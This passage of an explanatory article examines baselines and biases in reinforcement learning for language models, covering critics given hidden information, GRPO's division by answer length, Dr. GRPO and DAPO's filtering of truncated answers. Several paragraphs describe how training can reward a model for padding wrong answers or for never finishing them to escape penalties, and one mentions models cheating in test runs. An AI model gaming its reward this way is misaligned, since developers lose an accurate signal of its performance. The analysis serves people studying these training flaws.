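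The guarantee depends on the third network. If that network is too weak to detect the action in Φ, the penalty will be small even though Φ contains information about the action.

### Critics that know the answer

A language model usually gets one reward, after finishing its answer. The older way to get a baseline is to train a critic, a second network that predicts this reward from the prompt and the text so far. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of such training, the critic is usually about as large as the model and roughly doubles the memory needed.

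A critic can use information that the model doesn't have. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) applies the same independence condition to each token. The critic may receive a reference solution, or other answers to the same prompt and their rewards, but not the later tokens of the answer it is evaluating, that answer's reward or any later feedback on it. A reference solution is hidden from the model but fixed in advance. Other answers may be finished later, but the model writes them separately, so the token doesn't affect them. As in Pearl's argument about adjustment, the condition depends on whether the action affects the information, not on when the information arrives.

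Venkatraman and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter models on several reasoning tasks. The gain was largest in Sudoku, where the model filled in one cell at a time and the critic received the completed grid. An ordinary critic has to work out much of the puzzle to judge whether a partly filled grid can still be solved. In a task about predicting what programs do, the critic received three other answers and their rewards, and did better than the average reward of a group of answers, which an ordinary critic had failed to do. Each experiment used only two or three random seeds.

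A reference answer can also lead a model to overfit its training problems. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, deliberately used a small set of 1,460 mathematics problems. When the critic had the reference answer, training reward rose faster, but accuracy on a separate test peaked earlier and then declined. The independence condition concerns the reward on the training problems and doesn't guarantee better results on new ones.

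The benefit also depends on how much data goes into each update, since a larger batch averages out noise but leaves any bias in place. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared group averages with critics that had hidden information in more than 1,200 training runs. With small batches, the critics generally did better. In mathematics, the group average caught up at batches of 256 to 1,024 answers, and it overtook the version that relied most on the critic's predictions.

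Fitting the baseline can also leak information about the reward into it. If developers fit a critic to a batch of answers and then use it to calculate advantages for the same batch, the baseline depends on the rewards it is supposed to predict. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) warns that this biases the update. A critic flexible enough to memorise the batch's rewards would make every advantage zero. Venkatraman and colleagues use a baseline that mixes the critic's prediction with the average reward of the other answers, and they avoid this problem by choosing the mixture from earlier batches only.

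To reduce noise, some recent methods replace part of the final reward with the critic's predictions at later points in the answer. Qi and colleagues base the proportion replaced on the finished answer's length, so that the final reward keeps a similar weight for early tokens in short and long answers. If the critic is perfect, any proportion fixed in advance gives an unbiased signal, but a proportion based on final length may not, because the tokens receiving credit helped determine that length. In Qi and colleagues' small test, the length-based rule still balanced training speed and test accuracy better than the two fixed settings they tried.

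### Dividing by the length of the answer

GRPO, the algorithm in the length-penalty experiment, needs no critic because its baseline is the average reward of a group of answers. That average includes the answer's own reward, which changes only the size of the update, even though it seems to break the independence condition. Suppose four answers get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The right answer's advantage is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, compared with 1 if the baseline is the average of the other three. Each wrong answer's advantage is −0.25, compared with −0.33. In a group of four, GRPO's advantages are always three quarters of the unbiased ones.

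GRPO's treatment of length is a more serious problem. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that GRPO divides each answer's loss by the number of tokens in the answer, which isn't known until the answer is finished. The table shows the resulting signal per token.

| Answer | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with an advantage of 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
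| Wrong, with an advantage of −1 | −0.01 | −0.001 |

Each token of the long wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty. Training therefore favours long answers among the wrong ones and short answers among the right ones.

The division also stops the baseline b from cancelling out. If L is the answer's length, the subtracted term averages b × ∇E[1/L], which is zero only if changing the model's parameters doesn't change the average of 1/L. In effect, the model maximises (R − b)/L. For a wrong answer with a reward of 0, this is −b/L, which gets closer to zero as the answer gets longer. A model that can predict halfway through that its answer is probably wrong therefore does better by continuing to write. If it can't, and long and short answers are right equally often, the pressure towards short correct answers cancels the pressure towards long wrong ones.

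Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead. It also removes GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with both algorithms. Rewards and answer lengths rose together at first. After the reward gains slowed, GRPO's answers kept getting longer, but Dr. GRPO's didn't. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and Liu and colleagues report that it maintained reasoning performance.

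This is good evidence that GRPO's normalisation lengthens answers, but the experiment removed both divisions at once, so we can't attribute the whole effect to dividing by length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the proposed mechanism. It used a related training method that also spreads the signal over an answer's tokens, and models trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer answers than models trained only on right ones.

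Lengths from a finished model are harder to interpret. Wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reasoning is known to have lengthened during training, averaged 8,206 characters, while right answers averaged 4,965. Liu and colleagues suggest that hard questions lead to both longer answers and more mistakes, which would make difficulty a confounder. Before reinforcement learning, the averages were 1,039 and 621. Wrong answers were about 1.7 times as long as right ones both before and after, so these figures don't show that training lengthened wrong answers disproportionately.

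The fault wasn't limited to GRPO. The formula for PPO, the standard algorithm with a critic, doesn't divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found this division in all five open-source implementations they checked. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every text fills a window of the same length.

### Leaving answers out of training

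Developers limit how long an answer can be, and an answer that reaches the limit usually counts as wrong. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DAPO* that this adds noise, because it can penalize sound reasoning just for being long. When they left such answers out of the loss, training became more stable, and accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 30% to 36%. That gain equals about two of the competition's 30 problems.

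Leaving out unfinished answers selects on an intermediate feature, as does discarding test runs in which a model cheated. Suppose a short method always finishes and is right 40% of the time, while a long method finishes half the time and is right in 70% of those cases, or 35% of all attempts. The short method scores higher, 40% to 35%, if unfinished answers count as wrong, but the long method scores higher, 70% to 40%, if they are left out.

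Which method is better depends on how people will use the model. If the same limit will apply, an unfinished answer is a failure, and the short method is better. If users will allow more time, the long method's success rate could be anywhere from 35% to 85%, depending on how the unfinished answers would have ended. Yu and colleagues' rationale fits the second case, because they want to avoid teaching the model that sound reasoning is wrong.

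In training, unlike in a single evaluation, the model can adapt to filtering. A wrong answer that finishes gets a negative advantage, but one that runs past the length limit has no effect on training, so a model whose answer is going badly can avoid the negative advantage by never finishing. Yu and colleagues also tried an explicit length penalty, which rises linearly from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 point at 20,480. Adding this penalty, after another change to the algorithm, raised accuracy from 38% to 41%. Unlike the filter, it gives the model a reason to finish, and the developers decide how heavily to penalize extra length.

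Another of Yu and colleagues' filters selects on the reward itself but does no comparable harm. It drops every prompt for which the sampled answers are all correct or all incorrect, and draws new prompts until the batch is full. In such a group, every reward equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. Dropping it makes the average update larger without changing its direction. The same filter could bias training with a critic, because answers that are all correct can still have advantages above zero if the critic predicted a lower reward. Yu and colleagues used the group average as the baseline instead, and the filter raised accuracy from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any technique they added.
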